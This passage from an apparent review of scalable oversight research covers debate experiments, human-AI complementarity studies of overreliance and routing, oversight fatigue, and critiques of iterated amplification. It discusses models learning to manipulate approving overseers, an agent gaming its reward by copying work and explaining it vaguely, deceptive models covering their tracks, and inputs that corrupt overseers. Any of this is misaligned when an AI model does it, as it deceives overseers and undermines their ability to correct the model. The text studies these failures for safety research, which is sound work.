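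Debate beat consultancy on all nine. The more important comparison is with a judge who gets no help at all. Where the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On questions where the judge had all the information and lacked only ability, debate helped little or not at all:

| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
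|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The two judges in the middle are the most informative, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges might have done better with training, since language models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging arguments. That is plausible but would need testing, and it wouldn't explain poor judgments by a person who can't follow the mathematics.

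The researchers also let a model choose which answer to defend, as it would in real training. On the questions without a hidden text, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges who heard a single consultant were about equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the mistakes the model already makes. Judges who heard a debate were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but they also rejected more right ones.

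Average accuracy can hide the value of debate. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and judges who hear from a consultant accept 95% of its right answers and reject 20% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.20, or 83%. If judges of a debate accept only 85% of the right answers but reject half of the wrong ones, their accuracy is lower, at 79%, but they catch two and a half times as many of the model's mistakes. A developer whose model is usually right would probably prefer the debate judges.

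In all these cases, people judged models that developers had already trained to be honest, and the experimenters did not train any debater to win. Later work gives no strong reason to expect better results. In Engels and colleagues' 2025 debate game, the estimated success rate was barely better than guessing.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail even with a perfect judge, because a debater may know that a claim is false without being able to find the error in the argument for it. Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice splits her claim into ten parts. The first says that nothing in the lowest tenth of the possible range divides the number, the second says the same of the next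 tenth, and so on. Exactly one part is false, and Bob has to choose which to attack. Finding the factor could take longer than the age of the universe, so he has to guess, and nine times out of ten he attacks a true statement and loses.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes and others described it in 2020 after it arose unprompted in debates between people. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, since she only has to break an easy question into hard ones. One earlier solution required debaters to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, but this gives up debate's main advantage, which is that the judge can look at just one small piece of a huge argument.

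In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob gives each part a probability of being true instead of picking one to attack. Alice must then pick a part and state whether his figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, if nobody can tell where the factor is likely to be, Bob can give each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with exactly one being false. To win, Alice would have to show that one of these figures is wrong, which she can't do reliably because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

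The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with not much more computation than she uses. He doesn't need to find the flaw, only to be uncertain in a way that she can't improve on. (An earlier version of the proof had an error, which three of the researchers found and corrected. The definitions had relied on the probability of each part given the others, instead of the probability of each part taken separately.)

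Bob can also resist an honest Alice's sound argument by doubting many of its parts a little. If an argument depends on a hundred independent steps, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the whole to about 37%. Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when these probabilities change slightly. For a program, she might supply many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them hardly matter. A long mathematical proof in which every line is essential has no such redundancy. If she can't find a stable version, the judge rejects her correct argument because the method can't distinguish it from a false one with the same structure.

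## Do assisted people still catch the AI's mistakes?

An assistant can make a person more accurate without making them a better overseer. Suppose a person judges 60% of answers correctly and an AI judges 80% correctly. If the person accepts whatever the AI recommends, their accuracy rises to 80%, but they no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes. A developer could get the same judgements more cheaply from the AI alone. The person improves on the AI's judgements only in cases where they are right and the AI is wrong.

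### What a person can add

Complementarity is the condition in which a person and an AI together judge more accurately than the better of the two alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measures how much room there is for it with two quantities:

Ω = Pr(person right, AI wrong) and R = Pr(person wrong, AI right).

Ω is the opportunity, the share of questions on which the person could correct the AI. R is the risk, the share on which trusting the person would spoil a correct answer. A router is a rule that decides, for each question, whose answer to use. An ideal router would pick a correct answer whenever either of them had one, so its accuracy would be

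O = Pr(AI right) + Ω.

The researchers collected 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI assistant is lying or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three crowd workers answered each question without help, and the most common answer counted as the human answer. The results below compare people with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
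| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI alone was right on 65.3% of questions and people alone on 62.5%. On 12.7% of all questions, only people were right, and on 15.5%, only the AI was. An ideal router, which would send people just the questions that only they get right, would therefore score 78.0%. A real router beats the AI alone only if it sends people more questions from the 12.7% than from the 15.5%.

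People and the AI often get the same questions wrong, which leaves people fewer chances to correct it. If their errors were independent, people would be right and the AI wrong on 21.7% of questions (0.625 × 0.347), nine points more than the actual figure. Still, a model's errors overlapped less with people's than with another model's. On the held-out test questions, an ideal router between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would reach 74.9% accuracy, while one between either model and people would reach 78% to 79%. A person can therefore be a more useful second judge than another AI, even one that is slightly more accurate overall.

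Some of the differences between people and Sonnet followed a clear pattern. On one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet also accepted 15 safe tasks that people wrongly refused. On reports about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly accused an honest AI of deception in 31 cases that people judged correctly, but caught four deceptions that people missed.

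### Evidence without a verdict

The most encouraging results come from fact-checking. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users and asked whether each was accurate, using labels from trained fact-checkers as the correct answers. The AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

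The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual crowd workers 75.1%, and a majority vote among the workers 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest of the 1,918 got about 30 more sentences right than using the AI alone, which raised accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%.

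Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found difficult. They compared unassisted raters with nine groups that each saw different parts of the AI's work, with an average of about 72 people per group. Only the group that saw the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was clearly more accurate than the unassisted raters on the 280 sentences, scoring 73.3% compared with 67.3%.

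Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why. With evidence alone, raters improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no worse where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unassisted). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did even better where the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. This is overreliance, which means trusting an assistant when that trust isn't warranted. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out in the average.

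Every assisted group had read warnings that the AI could be misleading, but the warnings didn't prevent overreliance. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but they still relied too much on the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Showing two opposing AI arguments side by side, a simple form of debate, did prevent overreliance, but raters gained nothing from the arguments. They may have ignored them, as the arguments were twice as long as any other kind of help.

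The combined system reached 91.3% on the 280 sentences when it used a majority vote among evidence-assisted raters. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, practised raters working without help brought the combined system to 90.3%, and evidence no longer gave them a significant advantage. Showing them the verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. The best kind of assistance therefore depends on how good the person already is. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which may somewhat inflate the combined figures.

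### A wider range of questions

Fact-checking suits this approach because raters can read the sources themselves. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on questions about facts, science, long stories, reasoning puzzles and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and more than 420 crowd workers took part.

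On the 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and a human majority 49.9%. The best way of combining them scored 69.3%, about four questions more than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even an ideal router would have improved accuracy much less than in the safety study. The routers they tried used the AI's answer at least 93% of the time.

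One study tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But people improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. They tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, a wrong suggestion could replace the careful work a person would have done without it.

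The second kind of help, subtask delegation, is closer to the original idea of amplification. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People answered those where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could override its answers to the rest. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The test had only 122 questions, so the results are easier to judge as counts than as percentages.

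| Questions | Number | People alone | AI alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

The factual questions are the best evidence for delegation. People answered nearly half of the subtasks, and the combined answers beat both people and the AI. On the long stories, the combined answers also beat unassisted people, who got six right, but only matched the AI's own total. People received only 0.5% of the subtasks there, so the improvement probably came from handing the work to the AI. Xu and colleagues report an 18-point gain on very hard academic questions, which amounts to two questions.

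Delegation got all 17 deception questions wrong. These questions asked, for instance, whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, the model created subtasks about gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The subtasks thus left out the original question, whereas Ought's judges had missed evidence that an argument left out. Guessing would have done better than delegation, which suggests that many of the final answers didn't address the original question.

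### Fewer corrections with help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* used improved versions of both methods. Raters again saw a list of candidate answers, but the list no longer marked the AI's choice. For subtask delegation, the model had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it, a change intended to focus attention on the original question. Sonnet supplied the candidate answers and Gemini supplied the subtasks. 416 crowd workers gave 35,613 judgements.

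To see whether help preserved people's corrections, the researchers looked separately at the questions each model had got wrong on its own.

| Human majority | With candidate answers (Sonnet) | With subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

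The subtasks column shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Assisted raters were two points more accurate, but they also agreed with the AI more, which made them less useful for checking it. Gemini was wrong on about 36.6% of questions, and the share of all questions where it was wrong and the rater was right fell from 13.2% to about 8.0%. As a result, an ideal router's accuracy would fall from 76.6% to about 71%. With Sonnet's candidate answers, it would fall from 78.0% to about 72%.

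Some of the losses would matter in practice. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, people without help recognised the danger 89.7% of the time. This fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, although people got better at approving safe plans. But on questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Unassisted people had been very poor at these questions, so following the AI could do little to lower their accuracy.

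Pre-filled answers help explain the results for subtasks. The method was supposed to save people's effort for the subtasks the model was unsure of. But on questions about world cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person to answer. The model's confidence was estimated by having it answer each subtask several times and checking how often the answers agreed. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets the highest confidence score, so people were given finished answers to review even on subtasks where they might have corrected the model's mistake.

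In one example of this, a user had asked about research on the harmful effects of music, and raters had to choose the better of two replies. One reply ended by asking whether the findings resembled a film the user had watched. The assistant answered three subtasks, each with 100% confidence: the user's message didn't mention a film, the reply therefore contained an irrelevant reference, and the other reply was better. All three assisted raters agreed, while all three unassisted raters had chosen the reply that mentioned the film, as had the user. None of the raters could see the earlier conversation, where the film may well have come up, so the unassisted raters might have been lucky. But the third subtask gave the assisted raters the model's answer to the same question they had to judge.

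### Why routers miss the corrections

A developer could leave people unassisted and try to use their answers only where they are likely to be better than the AI's. This requires some sign of when the AI is wrong, and its confidence is the obvious candidate. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, the model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. But calibration isn't enough to show which answers people should check. A model that is right on 70% of all questions and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

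A router also needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart. In the safety study, the figure was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Rescaling the confidence improved its calibration but did not necessarily make it better at identifying errors. Xu and colleagues found a figure of about 0.5 on their deception questions, so their routers could not use confidence to find likely errors in the area where an overseer would most want a warning.

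The safety study compared 260 combinations of question set, confidence signal, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when the best-performing routing rule for each combination was chosen after the results were known, routing did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the better of the two sources. The results were slightly better when all the test questions were pooled, with one rule raising accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 68.0%. An ideal router would have reached 79.1%.

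Some routers rarely chose people's answers. One chose Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 questions on which people could have corrected Gemini. Another compared how consistently each side answered. On unsafe household tasks, it lost 39 human corrections because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts.

The researchers also tried a router that used the question's content instead of confidence. They based its rules on Xu and colleagues' findings, such as that people are good at spotting emotional manipulation and looking up simple facts, while AI is better at finding sabotage in routine technical work. On average, the router scored about a point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It beat the AI on one set of deception questions but lost by nearly seven points on the questions about world cultures. What people do better than AI seems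 to depend heavily on the task and model, so developers may have to measure it again whenever either changes.

Jain and colleagues' simple threshold worked because their AI's confidence fell on the sentences it got wrong, while people's accuracy fell much less. Their raters were also only seven points behind the AI, compared with 19 in Xu and colleagues' study. But the smaller gap can't be the whole explanation, because people and Sonnet were even closer in the safety study, where routing gained little.

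### How much weight can the comparisons bear?

The assistance may not have caused the fall in corrections from 36.7% to 20.6%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* warns that its comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters are observational. The researchers recruited each group in a separate study during July and August 2026, and their records don't show random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Each kind of help also came from only one model, so nobody can separate the effect of candidate answers from the effect of Sonnet.

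Data handling can also produce differences of this size. On the questions about world cultures, the researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in the wrong format, but it discarded almost none from raters who used the subtask form. Before the researchers fixed this, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions.

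On factual questions, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, but the assistant that wrote them couldn't search the web, while the version of Sonnet used for comparison could. The researchers also don't know how many raters searched for themselves. The result is therefore stronger evidence about badly informed help than about help in general.

All three studies relied on crowd workers, mostly without expertise in the subject. A chemist would probably be harder to mislead about chemistry than someone who had to trust the AI, and might also correct more of its mistakes without help. The safety study also kept only tests on which a model scored below 70% in screening, so its 12.7% opportunity doesn't measure how often people could correct an AI on everyday work.

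Even so, overreliance appeared in some form in all three studies, with different models and tasks. Jain and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they varied what each group saw of the same AI's work and tested a version of the assistance that avoided the problem. It seems fairly safe to conclude that showing people an AI's answer often makes them miss some errors they would have corrected on their own. The size of this effect is much less certain.

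### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

These experiments lasted a few hours per person. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage grows with time, because overseeing AI agents erodes the attention and skill that oversight requires. An agent carries out many steps by itself and produces plans, reasoning and results faster than a person can follow. It repeatedly asks for permission to continue, and the person gradually stops reading what they approve. They also get less practice at the work, so they are less able to take over when something goes wrong.

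The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in 1983, calling it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does for its operators, the less prepared they are for the rare emergencies it leaves to them. Mitchell and colleagues add that tired overseers can also damage the training signal. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, a model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve without much thought. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button had the same problem, but here the approvals would become less reliable as the model learned from them, which would further weaken the next round of oversight.

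Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and report no experiment of their own. Some of the studies they cite are directly relevant. In one, experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies are less so, such as early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity. We can infer little from that about whether an engineer will miss a bug after a year of supervising agents.

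Jain and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least over short periods. Average unassisted accuracy in their pool of raters rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, although many raters had worked with an AI assistant in between. Practice seems to have improved their judgment. But these raters decided every case themselves, usually about a single sentence, which is quite different practice from approving an agent's hundredth request of the day.

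The two positions partly agree, because Mitchell and colleagues also think better design can help. They suggest that people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so that the AI's judgement can't anchor theirs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* proposes testing the same idea. Jain and colleagues' evidence-only display works similarly, since raters who see quotations but no verdict must still reach their own. Mitchell and colleagues would also have overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

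People may dislike the measures that make them think harder, and a developer who follows user satisfaction will be tempted to remove them. Organisations could track how quickly overseers approve requests, or plant known errors to see whether overseers notice them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to it. For example, an overseer whose employer measures reading time can leave the page open without reading it. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, provided that the errors resemble real ones.

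They would also allow a direct test of the disagreement. An organisation could randomly assign overseers to see either evidence or verdicts for several months, and count how many planted errors each group catches. It could then take the assistant away for a day and count again. If the erosion argument is right, the group that saw verdicts should do worse on that day than it did at the start, and should decline more than the group that saw only evidence.

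## Does an amplified overseer keep the aims of the people in it?

In the experiments on assisted judgement, people made or contributed to the final decisions, but iterated amplification leaves people a shrinking share of the work. After several rounds, copies of a model do nearly all the work behind an answer, while the person at the top asks a few questions and combines the replies. Such an overseer could be extremely capable and still pursue something nobody in it wants. Christiano argues by induction that this needn't happen. An induction shows that something is true at the start and that each step keeps it true, so it remains true after any number of steps.

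### The argument

Christiano wants each agent to be corrigible, and doesn't try to carry a full set of human values from one round to the next. *Universality and security amplification* uses "corrigible" to mean that an agent cooperates with the person it works for. It is honest, volunteers useful information, follows instructions and helps people notice and correct mistakes. A newly hired assistant can behave this way on their first day, before they know what their employer cares about. The danger is an agent that optimises for something harmful, searching for the best way to reach a goal its users would reject.

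The argument runs as follows:

1. Begin with people and weak models that do no harmful optimisation.
2. Combine them so that the group is more capable, without adding any harmful optimisation.
3. Train a new model on the group's work in a way that adds none either.
4. Use copies of that model as the assistants in the next group, and repeat.

If all this works, harmful optimisation never enters the system. In 2017 Christiano thought there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that this basic strategy could eventually train safe agents as capable as any that ordinary reinforcement learning produces. He also warned that a small chance of error might grow exponentially with each round, in which case combining agents would have to make them more reliable as well as more capable.

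Whether the argument's starting point holds depends on who the people are. Wei Dai noted that the argument fails if the person is a religious fanatic who pursues their own values instead of trying to help the user. But developers can choose the people, so critics have mostly disputed the claims about combining and training.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky disputes the claim about combining with his "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", the group of one-day workers who never see the overall picture. He thinks the room in Searle's story understands Chinese even though the man inside doesn't, so a whole can understand what its parts don't. He argues that a whole can also lack its parts' good intentions. If the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man can't ask for a dish he likes, because he doesn't know that he is ordering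 dinner.

Suppose the workers are good people who each operate one part of a Turing machine. Their goodness has no effect on the program it runs. Even if each may write a different symbol for reasons of conscience, none of them knows what any symbol will do, and people can apply their values only to things they understand.

Christiano agrees that well-meaning parts can make a harmful whole, and says that his argument doesn't assume otherwise. He thinks misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. A Turing machine with a trillion parts, for example, is dangerous if some process has selected a harmful program for it to run, not just because no operator understands it. If the group contains no such process, he argues, nobody needs to understand the whole.

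One commenter called this self-delusion, since even ordinary people who act on others' behalf often serve their own interests. Christiano replied that removing the pressure towards misalignment was his goal, and that he had not claimed to have done it already. That is a fair answer, but someone still has to establish that nothing in the group's work amounts to a search for a harmful result, and a worker who sees only a fragment of the work can't easily do this.

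### A whole that outsmarts its members

Yudkowsky describes one way the pressure could arise. A very large group might in effect run a genetic algorithm by trying many variations of an idea, keeping the ones its members approve of, and varying those again. If this produced something much smarter than the members, with their approval as its goal, he would expect it to manipulate them, because people "are not secure systems". This could happen without any member wanting it, as long as each passed on whatever impressed them.

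Christiano accepts that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. He thinks the remaining dispute is about whether cognitive work can be divided. If a hard problem splits into parts that people can solve by ordinary reasoning, the group can become more capable without a blind search. But if the group can succeed only by generating a vast number of ideas and keeping the ones that score well, the search that makes it capable is also a source of danger. He hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results, and to test them.

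The later experiments on delegation mostly trained models to maximise a score, so they don't provide this test. If anything, they show how easily the pressure to maximise a score can distort delegation. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded a model for the number of its helpers that succeeded, it learned to start many helpers on pointless jobs.

Harmful optimisation could also result from two questions that seem harmless. In Christiano's example, a worker asks, "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. The worker then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Suppose the user is a city council that wants better transport, and the first answer is that it wants the shortest average journey. The best plan by that standard might include keeping noise forecasts from the council, since they could change its mind. The group would then have produced a plan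 to deceive the council, even though each worker gave a helpful answer to a reasonable question.

Christiano's remedy is to ask instead, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is this, what should I do?" A helpful worker would see that the guess could be wrong and suggest consulting the council. The difference is so slight that Wei Dai and another reader both misunderstood the example, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had done the same. Christiano also didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to remain corrigible. So besides common sense and good intentions, the people in the group need to know which kinds of question lead to harmful optimisation. Christiano expected the scheme to go well only if researchers made progress on the theory.

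### What does the next model learn?

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that "preserve alignment" isn't a valid concept, because whether an agent is aligned depends on its tasks and powers. A spam filter is safe as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Each round gives the new model harder tasks and more options, so its predecessor's good behaviour on easier tasks is weak evidence that the new model is aligned. A commenter on one of his later essays imagined an AI that has no view about how much energy it should use. It starts at one watt and uses ten times as much after each round. Nobody minds for several rounds, but after ten it uses 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce, although its aims haven't changed.

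When they discussed this, Christiano confirmed that he meant something stronger by alignment. An aligned agent, in his sense, takes no unaligned actions and also judges the next agent in a way that preserves alignment, including that agent's ability to judge the one after it, and so on. Armstrong accepted that induction on this property would be valid but found the property much less intuitive. He thought any such property would most likely fail to carry over, prove too narrow to be useful, or already contain a full account of what people value, in which case the induction would add nothing. One reply was that the early agents needn't maximise anything simple. An agent that knows it doesn't know what people want, and therefore asks them, might stay safe for many rounds.

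Armstrong worries about what distillation would copy. He has no real objection to distillation itself, since whether a model can copy a group is mostly a matter for experiment. Suppose a planner asks several copies of a model to plan and stops them all as soon as she sees a plan she likes. The next model learns to produce, as fast as possible, plans that she will like. Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds the models will be extremely good at manipulating her. She could look for corrupted copies, but this would favour copies that appear uncorrupted, and she would be using copies of the same model to look.

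A small bias is enough to start this. Suppose one plan in ten uses a rhetorical trick that doubles its chance of acceptance, and each new model produces plans in the same proportions as the ones she accepted. The odds that a plan uses the trick start at 1 to 9 and double every round. After five rounds they are 32 to 9, so 78% of plans use it. Nobody chose this outcome, and she may have thought each plan reasonable when she accepted it.

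The assistants could also steer her without lying. She can't read everything herself, so she relies on them to summarise the evidence and predict what each plan would do. Armstrong compares her to a king with all-seeing ministers, who can push him towards almost any decision by choosing which true things to tell him. They don't have to conspire, because a bias they all share has the same effect. This worry seems realistic, given the raters who adopted an AI's wrong verdicts after reading its reasoning.

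Dai replied that Armstrong had overlooked corrigibility. Learning to be helpful may tolerate more mistakes than learning values, because an AI with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist correction, whereas it would probably take a larger error to turn a helpful AI against its user. Dai added that this advantage might turn out not to be real when people look more closely. Another commenter hoped that people could inspect the group's work, since it consists of tasks they can understand, but admitted that distillation complicates this.

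Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about training than Armstrong. He compares it to natural selection, which favoured whatever spread the most copies of its genes but produced people who don't explicitly aim to do that. Training a system very hard to do X might similarly produce one that does X without aiming at X. Christiano thinks the analogy shows that the problem exists but not much about how hard it is, because no one was trying to prevent it when humans evolved. Developers can train on cases where the intended goal and other possible goals lead to different actions, and use an overseer nearly as smart as the model. He also compares training for corrigibility to breeding animals for docility, which should be easier than breeding them to care about something precise and complicated. Most of these advantages depend on the overseer being able to tell why the model behaves well.

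### Informed oversight

An overseer can be smarter than a model and still be unable to judge it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A. When A takes action y, it receives the reward B(y), but B cares about the action's value, U(y). The rewards work as intended if, as far as A can tell, maximizing B(y) also maximizes U(y). This can fail because A may know things about its action that B doesn't. Suppose B wants an original painting, and A copies one from an obscure catalogue. B may not recognise the copy, even if B is the better artist and critic.

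Informed oversight is the problem of giving the overseer enough information about how the agent reached its answer to reward the agent correctly. One suggestion is to build a second model that shares the agent's parameters and explains the agent's actions. If the agent's internal state represents the fact that the painting is a copy, the second model might be able to report it.

Another suggestion is to add a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's evaluation of the agent's action. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this can go wrong when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose the agent is a poor painter and the scores are as follows:

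| What the agent does | Evaluation | Explanation bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a painting and admits it | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Paints something original and explains how | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Copies a painting and explains vaguely | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The agent does best by copying and being vague. A larger bonus would fix this example but would also encourage the agent to choose easily explained actions over better ones.

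The overseer could instead refuse to reward anything it doesn't understand. Christiano objects that every action has some consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't, so actions don't divide clearly into those it understands and those it doesn't. An agent that gets no credit for knowledge its overseer lacks has no reason to use that knowledge to help. The agent would then fall behind less careful rivals, and developers might stop using it.

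Hubinger describes a version in which the amplified overseer inspects the model it is training. With each change to the group that the model imitates, the person and her copies of the current model examine the new model for signs of deception. They use tools that reveal what happens inside the model, and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. This overseer is always at least as strong as any group the model has learned to imitate.

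The model could still become stronger than the group by finding a more efficient way to do the same work, which it must do for the method to compete with others. Hiding deception may also be easier than detecting it, even for a weaker model. The poor odds in Engels and colleagues' oversight games are a reason to take this seriously. Hubinger adds that a deceptive model might start to cover its tracks, so the overseer would have to catch it early. It might be easier to verify a simpler property that rules out deception. For example, the overseer could check that the model chooses each answer only for its closeness to what the group would say, not for its consequences.

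### Questions too simple to mislead

A person can mean well and still respond badly to certain inputs. Christiano uses the word "attack" for a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might convince him, and so every copy of him, to sabotage the group. Security amplification is the problem of combining such agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The aim is to make attacks harder to find with each round of amplification, until nobody can find one.

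Christiano's main idea is to limit what each worker sees. Suppose every worker breaks down on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". If an attacker sends this phrase to a group that uses meta-execution, one worker sees "not", another sees "playing" and a third sees "solitaire". A fourth works out what the phrase means from pointers to the other three, without reading it. The attacker therefore has to create a situation in which the workers produce the phrase themselves, and the workers can make this harder by varying their wording at random.

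To make the idea more precise, Christiano imagines picking questions at random by various harmless methods. If µ(Q) is the chance of picking question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

One of the methods, used half the time, is to pick another question and then take one of its subquestions. This makes a subquestion that comes up in many contexts likely, and therefore simple. For example, "When did it happen?" could be a subquestion of both whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose 1,000 equally likely questions each have 16 subquestions, including this one. It is then at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as likely as any one of the original questions, so it is about five bits simpler.

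If every complex question breaks down into simpler ones, the workers eventually reach questions too simple to divide. The hope is that these are also too simple to contain an attack. Christiano suggests testing this by trying random questions on a careful person. Ten people who each wrote one every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, so 100 million would take 50 years. But he thinks people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often, which could cut the 50 years to between five years and a few weeks.

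He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits). He didn't know where in between the attacks would begin. He was also sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one.

Some attacks may work despite the division. An argument could mislead the person who reads it, the people who check its individual steps and the people who check those checks. More rounds would then not make such an argument harder for an attacker to find, though Christiano wasn't sure whether one that passed every check should count as misleading. A critic also pointed out that meta-execution can run any program, so an attacker's input might make the group as a whole compute something harmful even if no single worker is corrupted. Christiano later wrote that the basic approach still seemed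 plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

### Do restricted workers still understand?

Limiting what workers see also deprives the group of any skill that people can use only on whole inputs, such as a radiologist's ability to spot a tumour. For example, if no worker is allowed to read a whole French sentence, the group may have to translate it with a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still work out almost anything by reasoning.

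In 2018 Dai argued that the group would lose more than French, because people's understanding of language, and of what it means to be helpful, may also be stored in a form they can use only on whole requests. Suppose a council asks for an "accessible" tram line. This could mean low fares or wheelchair access, and someone who read the whole request would know which. A worker who sees only the word might not notice that it is ambiguous. Dai expected such an overseer to take requests too literally and to be poor at weighing what users ask for against what they need.

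Armstrong similarly argues that workers need context to judge trade-offs. A worker told to drive someone to a meeting, for example, must decide how much it matters if the car hits a pigeon. It matters a lot if the bird is the last male of its species and much less if it is one of too many in a city. But giving every worker the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the task, and listing every possible trade-off in advance would be as hard as the original problem.

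The group could try to learn these things from books or by questioning people, but Dai thought this would lead to the same dilemma. If the group learns in large pieces, an input might corrupt the people it then learns from. If it learns in small pieces, it misses what it needs to know. He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that nobody had made clear how it could be.

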